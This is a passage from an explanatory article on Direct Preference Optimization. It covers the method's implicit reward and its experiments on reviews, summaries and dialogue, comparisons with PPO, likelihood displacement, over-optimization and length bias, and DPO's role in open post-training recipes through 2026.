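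The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Without it, training would not slow down once the probabilities of a pair's answers had shifted far enough, and since the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, training could keep lowering the probability of rejected answers indefinitely. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an existing method that lacks such a weight. Asked to summarize Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" over and over.

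The margin measures change from the reference model, so a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model now favours the preferred answer. In the example, the odds between the two answers shifted by a factor of about 20. If the reference model had made the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the preferred one, the rejected answer would still be about 5 times as likely after training. The ideal RLHF policy can also favour the rejected answer when the reference model strongly favours it. This follows from the algebra in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), although the paper treats this outcome as a difference between the two methods.

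### "Secretly a reward model"

The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, refers to the *implicit reward*, β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], in the last column of the table above. Anyone with the trained model and the reference model can compute this reward for any answer and use it to rank answers, as they would with a separate reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that writing the reward this way does not limit which preferences DPO can learn. They call two reward functions equivalent if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to one prompt, for instance, changes neither the choices that Bradley-Terry predicts nor the best policy. By the theorem, every class of equivalent rewards contains one that has the implicit form, provided that the reference model gives every answer a probability above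 zero. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class produces it. They also prove that each class contains only one such reward.

They used the same analysis to explain why PPO is often unstable. Leaving out β log Z(x) doesn't change which policy is best, but it can make the gradient estimates vary widely from sample to sample. PPO implementations compensate imperfectly, with a critic or by subtracting the score of a human-written answer, whereas DPO's implicit reward already includes the correction.

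Theorem 1 covers what the formula can express if the policy can be any probability distribution. It doesn't determine which reward DPO will find from a finite dataset, or with a real network. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) constructed a case with three answers, true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single adjustable parameter. That parameter can raise the probability of the first answer only by lowering that of the second. If most comparisons are between the first answer and the third, DPO makes the first more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely, and the average reward ends up lower than at the start. This happens even with unlimited data and no labelling errors beyond those Bradley-Terry assumes.

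In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested how well the implicit reward works as a reward model. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models from the same six language models and the same preference data. The implicit models often ranked new answers less accurately, especially when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the implicit models' heavier reliance on exact wording. On mathematics and code, which were absent from the training data, the implicit models did as well or better.

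A model can also rank answers well without being able to write them. In another of their experiments, the task was to find a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time on new networks, but the model never produced a valid route itself.

### Film reviews with a known reward

The first experiment in the DPO paper tested how well the method optimizes the RLHF objective. The task was to continue the opening of a film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward, so the researchers could measure success exactly. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on IMDb reviews, had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and used the classifier to label all six pairs in each set.

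A method can always get more reward by letting the policy move further from the reference model, so the researchers compared reward at equal KL divergence. They ran the methods 22 times in total, varying how tightly each run held the policy to the reference model, and measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 training steps. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It beat even a version of PPO that used the classifier's scores directly and so had no reward model errors. Since DPO and PPO have the same objective, this is evidence that DPO optimizes it better on a small model. It is only weak evidence of how well DPO learns from human preferences, which are much less consistent than those of a classifier that always prefers the more positive text.

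### Reddit summaries and news articles

For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used Reddit posts and a public set of human comparisons between summaries. DPO and PPO both started from the same SFT version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged each method's summaries against ones written by people. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice of tokens more random, PPO's performance could fall to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO's dropped much less. The researchers barely tuned DPO's beta to get these results, setting it to 0.5 here and 0.1 in most other experiments. Simply fine-tuning on the preferred summaries did not significantly improve on the SFT model.

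The researchers recruited 25 volunteers, mainly computer science students and recent graduates at Stanford, to check GPT-4's judgment. The volunteers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments. The sampling error is about six percentage points either way, and probably more because each volunteer judged many pairs. Two people who judged the same pair agreed only 65% of the time.

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its judgments depended on the prompt. The table shows how often each judge chose a method's summaries over PPO summaries sampled at temperature 0.

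| Judge | DPO | SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 58% | 43% |
| GPT-4, asked also to consider conciseness | 54% | 32% |
| GPT-4, asked only about the main points | 47% | 27% |

With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 would have rated DPO slightly behind PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that with this prompt GPT-4 rated longer, more repetitive summaries higher than people did, so they used the other prompt for their main results. That was reasonable, but changing the prompt moved DPO's result by seven points, more than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO against human-written summaries, so the human study is better evidence that DPO was ahead on this task.

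They also had the two Reddit-trained models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. At a temperature of 0.25, the figures were 31% and 23%. DPO still outperformed PPO on unfamiliar text, even though PPO had trained on additional unlabeled Reddit posts, which DPO cannot use.

### Dialogue without a working PPO baseline

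The last experiment used 170,000 conversations between people and an AI assistant, released by the AI company Anthropic. Each ends with two possible replies and a label for the one a person preferred. No SFT model was available, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the preferred replies and then applied DPO. GPT-4 compared the model's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset.

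Rafailov and colleagues could not properly compare DPO with PPO on dialogue. They tried a publicly available model that others had trained with PPO on the same data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B. Instead, they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough proxy for what PPO could achieve. In this method, the fine-tuned model generates 128 replies and a reward model selects one. It is far too slow for everyday use, and its results stopped improving at around 64 to 128 replies. DPO matched or beat it while generating a single reply, and was the only practical method tested that improved on the dataset's preferred replies. Because the comparison with PPO was indirect, the result is better evidence that DPO is efficient than that it beats PPO.

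GPT-4, the judge, could also be wrong. When a user asked for 7 plus 2, the DPO model answered 9, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". The dataset's preferred reply was 11, which GPT-4 chose and described as accurate.

Rafailov and colleagues wrote in the conference proceedings abstract that DPO "improves response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue". The wording in the latest version of the paper, "matches or improves", fits the dialogue evidence better. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and left larger ones to future work. They also noticed that DPO's win rate in dialogue dipped slightly late in training, and asked whether this was over-optimization, in which a policy exploits errors in its learned reward.

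## How DPO spread, where it fails and how it is used now, 2023 to 2026

DPO was slow to catch on. When the paper came out in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models, and most supposedly aligned open models had only undergone supervised fine-tuning. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert recalls that it took people until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work. Two models he worked on, Zephyr-beta in October and Tülu 2 in November, then made it popular.

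Both used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which an AI model had judged the answers. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), Ivison, Wang and colleagues measured how much the choice of data matters. They trained the 13-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 2 with DPO on each of 14 datasets and averaged its scores over six kinds of test. The average was 56.8 before DPO, 61.0 after DPO on UltraFeedback, and 58.1 after DPO on Anthropic's human comparisons, which the original DPO paper had used. Training on a 2024 collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, lowered the average to 51.5, mainly because the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. UltraFeedback helped most with truthfulness and following instructions. No dataset changed the score for factual knowledge by more than a point.

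By March 2024, nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard used DPO, according to *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024). Meta used DPO in Llama 3 that year. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, made DPO one stage of a longer recipe, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem.

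### Does DPO match PPO?

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO was winning on academic benchmarks when the most successful products, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with reward models and PPO. They suspected that academic researchers had tuned PPO badly. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut the share of introductory problems that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts from 38.6% to 18.0%. Three changes raised it to 44.4%: rescaling the estimates of how much better than expected each answer was, using much larger batches, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy.

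With this tuning, PPO beat DPO on every task. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the PPO model's reply 42% of the time and the DPO model's 30%, and judged the rest ties. On CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, the PPO model solved 22.4% and the SFT model 15.2%. The DPO model solved none because it wrote meaningless fragments of code.

A score of zero looks more like a failed training run than a measure of what DPO can do. PPO also had better information, since it learned from running its own programs against tests, while DPO learned from correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset. But Xu and colleagues tried *iterative DPO* too, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a test labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs before the cycle repeats. It learned from the same test results as PPO and still solved only 3.2%,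 well below the SFT model, so poor data can't be the whole explanation on this task.

Training data explained much more of the gap between DPO and PPO in a safety experiment with Llama 2 7B. Plain DPO produced safe answers 55.4% of the time, compared with 99.5% for PPO. When Xu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's safe answers, much as the original DPO paper recommends, DPO's rate rose to 71.8%. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9%. But the iterative models remained much less helpful than the PPO model.

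Xu and colleagues also make a theoretical argument, using an example with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never gives C. The data contain one comparison, in which a person preferred A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, so a policy that gives A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time is optimal under DPO. PPO can't learn this policy, because its KL penalty becomes infinite when a policy gives an answer that the reference model never gives.

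The proof depends on C having zero probability, but real language models give every answer some probability, however small. Once C's probability is positive, a reward model fitted to the same comparison can also score C highly, and PPO could then favour C too. In practice, the methods differ because PPO samples answers as it trains, so the KL penalty applies to answers the policy has begun to write, while DPO computes its loss only on answers in the dataset.

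Ivison and colleagues ran a more even comparison, training the same Tülu 2 model with DPO and PPO on the same five datasets. PPO came out 0.7 points ahead on average. It led by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 on truthfulness. Nearly all of the safety lead came from training on the older of two Chatbot Arena datasets, after which PPO scored 79.4 on safety and DPO 67.3. With each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within 0.7 points of each other. The choice of dataset moved DPO's average by almost ten points, so a team with limited time would gain more from better data than from switching to PPO. Increasing the size of PPO's reward model from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised its overall average by only 0.6 points.

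### Training on the model's own answers

PPO and DPO differ in their loss and their data. PPO uses *on-policy* data, which the model generates as it trains, while standard DPO uses *offline* data, collected beforehand. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues separated the effects of loss and data in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they copied the latest weights to the version of the model that generated the answers. They compared the results with GRPO, a relative of PPO that drops the critic and scores each answer against the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.

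| Training method | Weights updated for sampling | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every step | 58.1% | 75.2% |

AlpacaEval 2 uses an AI judge, in this case GPT-4, to compare answers to everyday requests, and corrects for length. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally on mathematics. Which did better on everyday requests depended on the test, and GRPO led on Arena-Hard when GPT-4o was the judge (54.3 to 50.4). Both did much better than offline DPO, even though the starting model had written the offline answers. Those answers matched the model at the start of training but evidently became less useful as it changed.

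In mathematics, updating the weights of the model that generates answers only every 100 steps gave 58.9%, as good as updating them every step. Less frequent updates save time because many machines can generate answers in parallel without waiting for each training step. But online DPO loses much of DPO's original simplicity because answers have to be generated and labelled during training. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program to check mathematical answers and, for everyday requests, a separate reward model to pick the best and worst answer from each group.

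Researchers are still trying to get this benefit without repeated sampling. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a separate preference model on the original pairs and uses its estimated probabilities as targets in place of yes-or-no labels. The paper treats iterative DPO as the strong baseline.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

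DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training has moved the preferred answer's log-ratio to −3 and the rejected answer's to −8. The margin is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.474, even though the preferred answer is now 20 times less likely than at the start and the rejected one about 3,000 times less likely.

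When the preferred answer's probability falls, other answers must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) called this fall *likelihood displacement* and studied where the probability goes. In their simplest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of it went to "Yes". When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" also collapsed, but harmless variants such as "yes" gained the most.

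Their explanation starts with how a language model picks a word. The model compares its internal state with a vector for each word, and a closer match makes the word more likely. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's vector. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what they share, including their negative meaning. What remains can point towards "Yes".

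The same thing can happen with whole answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals to unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. To find the pairs responsible, they proposed a similarity score:

CHES = H(preferred) · H(rejected) − ‖H(preferred)‖²

H is the sum of the model's internal vectors over an answer's tokens, and a higher score means the model represents the two answers more similarly. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals. It worked better than another common remedy, which adds an SFT term to the loss:

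L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w|x)

This term grows when the preferred answer becomes less likely, and λ sets its strength. Filtering addresses the cause, but it requires running the model over the dataset first and leaves fewer training pairs.

A fall in the probability of the preferred answers isn't always a bad sign. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, point out that the reference model has usually just been trained to imitate those answers, so any substantial change to the model, even an improvement, will tend to make them less likely. In their experiments, output quality rose at first as the preferred answers' probability fell, then declined as it fell further.

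### Over-optimization and longer answers

The original DPO paper left open whether DPO suffers from over-optimization, in which training exploits errors in a learned reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had measured this problem in ordinary RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. In 2024, Rafailov and Finn, two of DPO's original authors, were part of the team that tested DPO for over-optimization.

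Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of beta, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the dataset's summaries. Win rates rose as the models moved away from the reference model, then fell. With a weak constraint, performance peaked after only a quarter of the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO:

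R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

Here R is the quality of the output, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Quality peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the data support the rise and fall in quality more firmly than they support this exact formula. The smallest model's quality started to decline almost immediately, while the largest model was more robust.

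The proposed cause is that the data constrains the policy too little. A dataset covers a tiny part of all possible answers, so many different policies achieve the same loss on it, including some that favour answers nobody judged. Neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted which DPO models would win more comparisons, so developers have to generate answers and evaluate them to know when to stop training. A larger beta helps, and so does IPO, a variant whose loss is (margin − 1)². IPO stops pushing the two answers apart once the margin reaches 1, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling slightly as the margin grows.

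Length is the easiest symptom to see. Park and colleagues, a Stanford group that included Rafailov, Ermon and Finn, found only a slight preference for longer answers in the data. In Anthropic's dialogues, preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. DPO models trained on such data wrote answers about twice as long. As a remedy, Park and colleagues subtracted a penalty of α per token from the reward and repeated DPO's derivation. The penalty ends up inside the logistic function:

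L = −log σ( margin + α|y_w| − α|y_l| )

where |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the extra term is 0.5. The formula then predicts the person's choice with 62% confidence before any training. Length already explains part of the choice, so the model learns less from that pair. At equal average length, win rates judged by GPT-4 improved by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries compared with ordinary DPO at a higher beta.

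The length penalty doesn't prevent over-optimization in general. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tried it and saw the same rise and fall, so length is only one of the features a model can exploit. Other methods change how the loss treats length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports answers 10% to 40% shorter with better overall performance. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length and uses no reference model.

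*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts these and many other variants by how they change the data, the learning procedure, the constraint on the policy, and properties such as length. The gains are often small. In 2026, Yang and colleagues tested their own variant on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it beat plain DPO by 0.55 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.7 on Arena-Hard. Lambert thinks the algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data, which fits the results of Ivison and colleagues.

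### From language models back to robots

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) trains a robot's policy directly on comparisons, much as DPO trains a language model. Sadigh's earlier method learned a reward function first. Joey Hejna wrote the paper with Rafailov, Harshit Sikchi, Finn, Scott Niekum, Bradley Knox and Sadigh.

A robot takes many actions in a row, and a short clip may end before it has achieved anything. The method therefore assumes that people judge a clip by *regret*, meaning how far each action fell short of the best one available, and not by the reward collected so far. A robot arm that moves straight towards a drawer handle has low regret even if the clip ends before the drawer opens. Under this assumption, and leaving out a discount for later actions, the chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

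P(A preferred to B) = σ( α Σ_A log π(action|situation) − α Σ_B log π(action|situation) )

Each sum runs over the actions in one clip, and α is a scale factor. Training needs only a logistic loss on recorded clips. Unlike Sadigh's 2017 method, this method doesn't require the designer to list features, but it also doesn't choose its own queries.

Hejna and his co-authors proved that, with limited comparisons, infinitely many policies can minimize a loss like DPO's, and that some of these policies favour behaviour absent from the data. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues built on this proof and reported that over-optimization has persisted in applications to robot control and image generation.

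### DPO's place in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning central to post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. Post-training methods changed again in 2026. Developers of models such as MiMo-V2-Flash, DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra train several specialist models, then use distillation to combine their skills by training a single student model on the specialists' outputs.

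Several open recipes still use DPO before or after reinforcement learning, as a stage that takes relatively little compute. The best evidence of what it contributes comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its fully open models. When the developers continued to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on answers from the stronger Qwen3 32B, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. They then paired the same answers with ones from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B and trained with DPO, and the average rose to 72.9.

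The developers assumed that the larger model's answer in each pair was better, without having a person or AI judge compare the two. They call the approach *delta learning* because the model learns from the difference in quality between the answers. The preferred answer doesn't have to be better than what the model already writes. This use is very different from DPO's original purpose of learning what people want, and the gains were mostly in mathematics and code.

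A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model compared the stages:

| Training stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT and RLVR | 71.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 74.1 |

Each figure comes from one evaluation run, and reinforcement learning ran for 1,000 steps, so a longer run might change the order of the two middle rows. DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 67.8 to 75.1, but slightly lowered the score on following precise instructions, which reinforcement learning then raised. During reinforcement learning of the 7-billion-parameter model, generating answers took about 14 times as much computing as updating the weights. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids that generation step, but the developers still had to limit the amount of DPO data because stopping early was important for good results.

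Other open models use DPO in different ways. Lambert's lecture lists SmolLM3, which applied DPO to reasoning as Olmo 3 did, and Liquid AI's LFM2, which used a length-normalized version on partly fresh data. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 combined DPO with a related loss in one offline stage. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B reversed the Olmo order and went through SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. Safety researchers also use DPO when they need a realistic but affordable training process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, copies Olmo 3's SFT stage and its DPO stage of 150,000 pairs but leaves out reinforcement learning.

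Lambert concludes that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one, and that most laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. His judgment carries some weight because his own teams had much of their success with DPO. He believes that the latest GPT models use the specialist-and-distillation recipe, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their full training recipes, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them still includes a DPO stage in training its strongest models.
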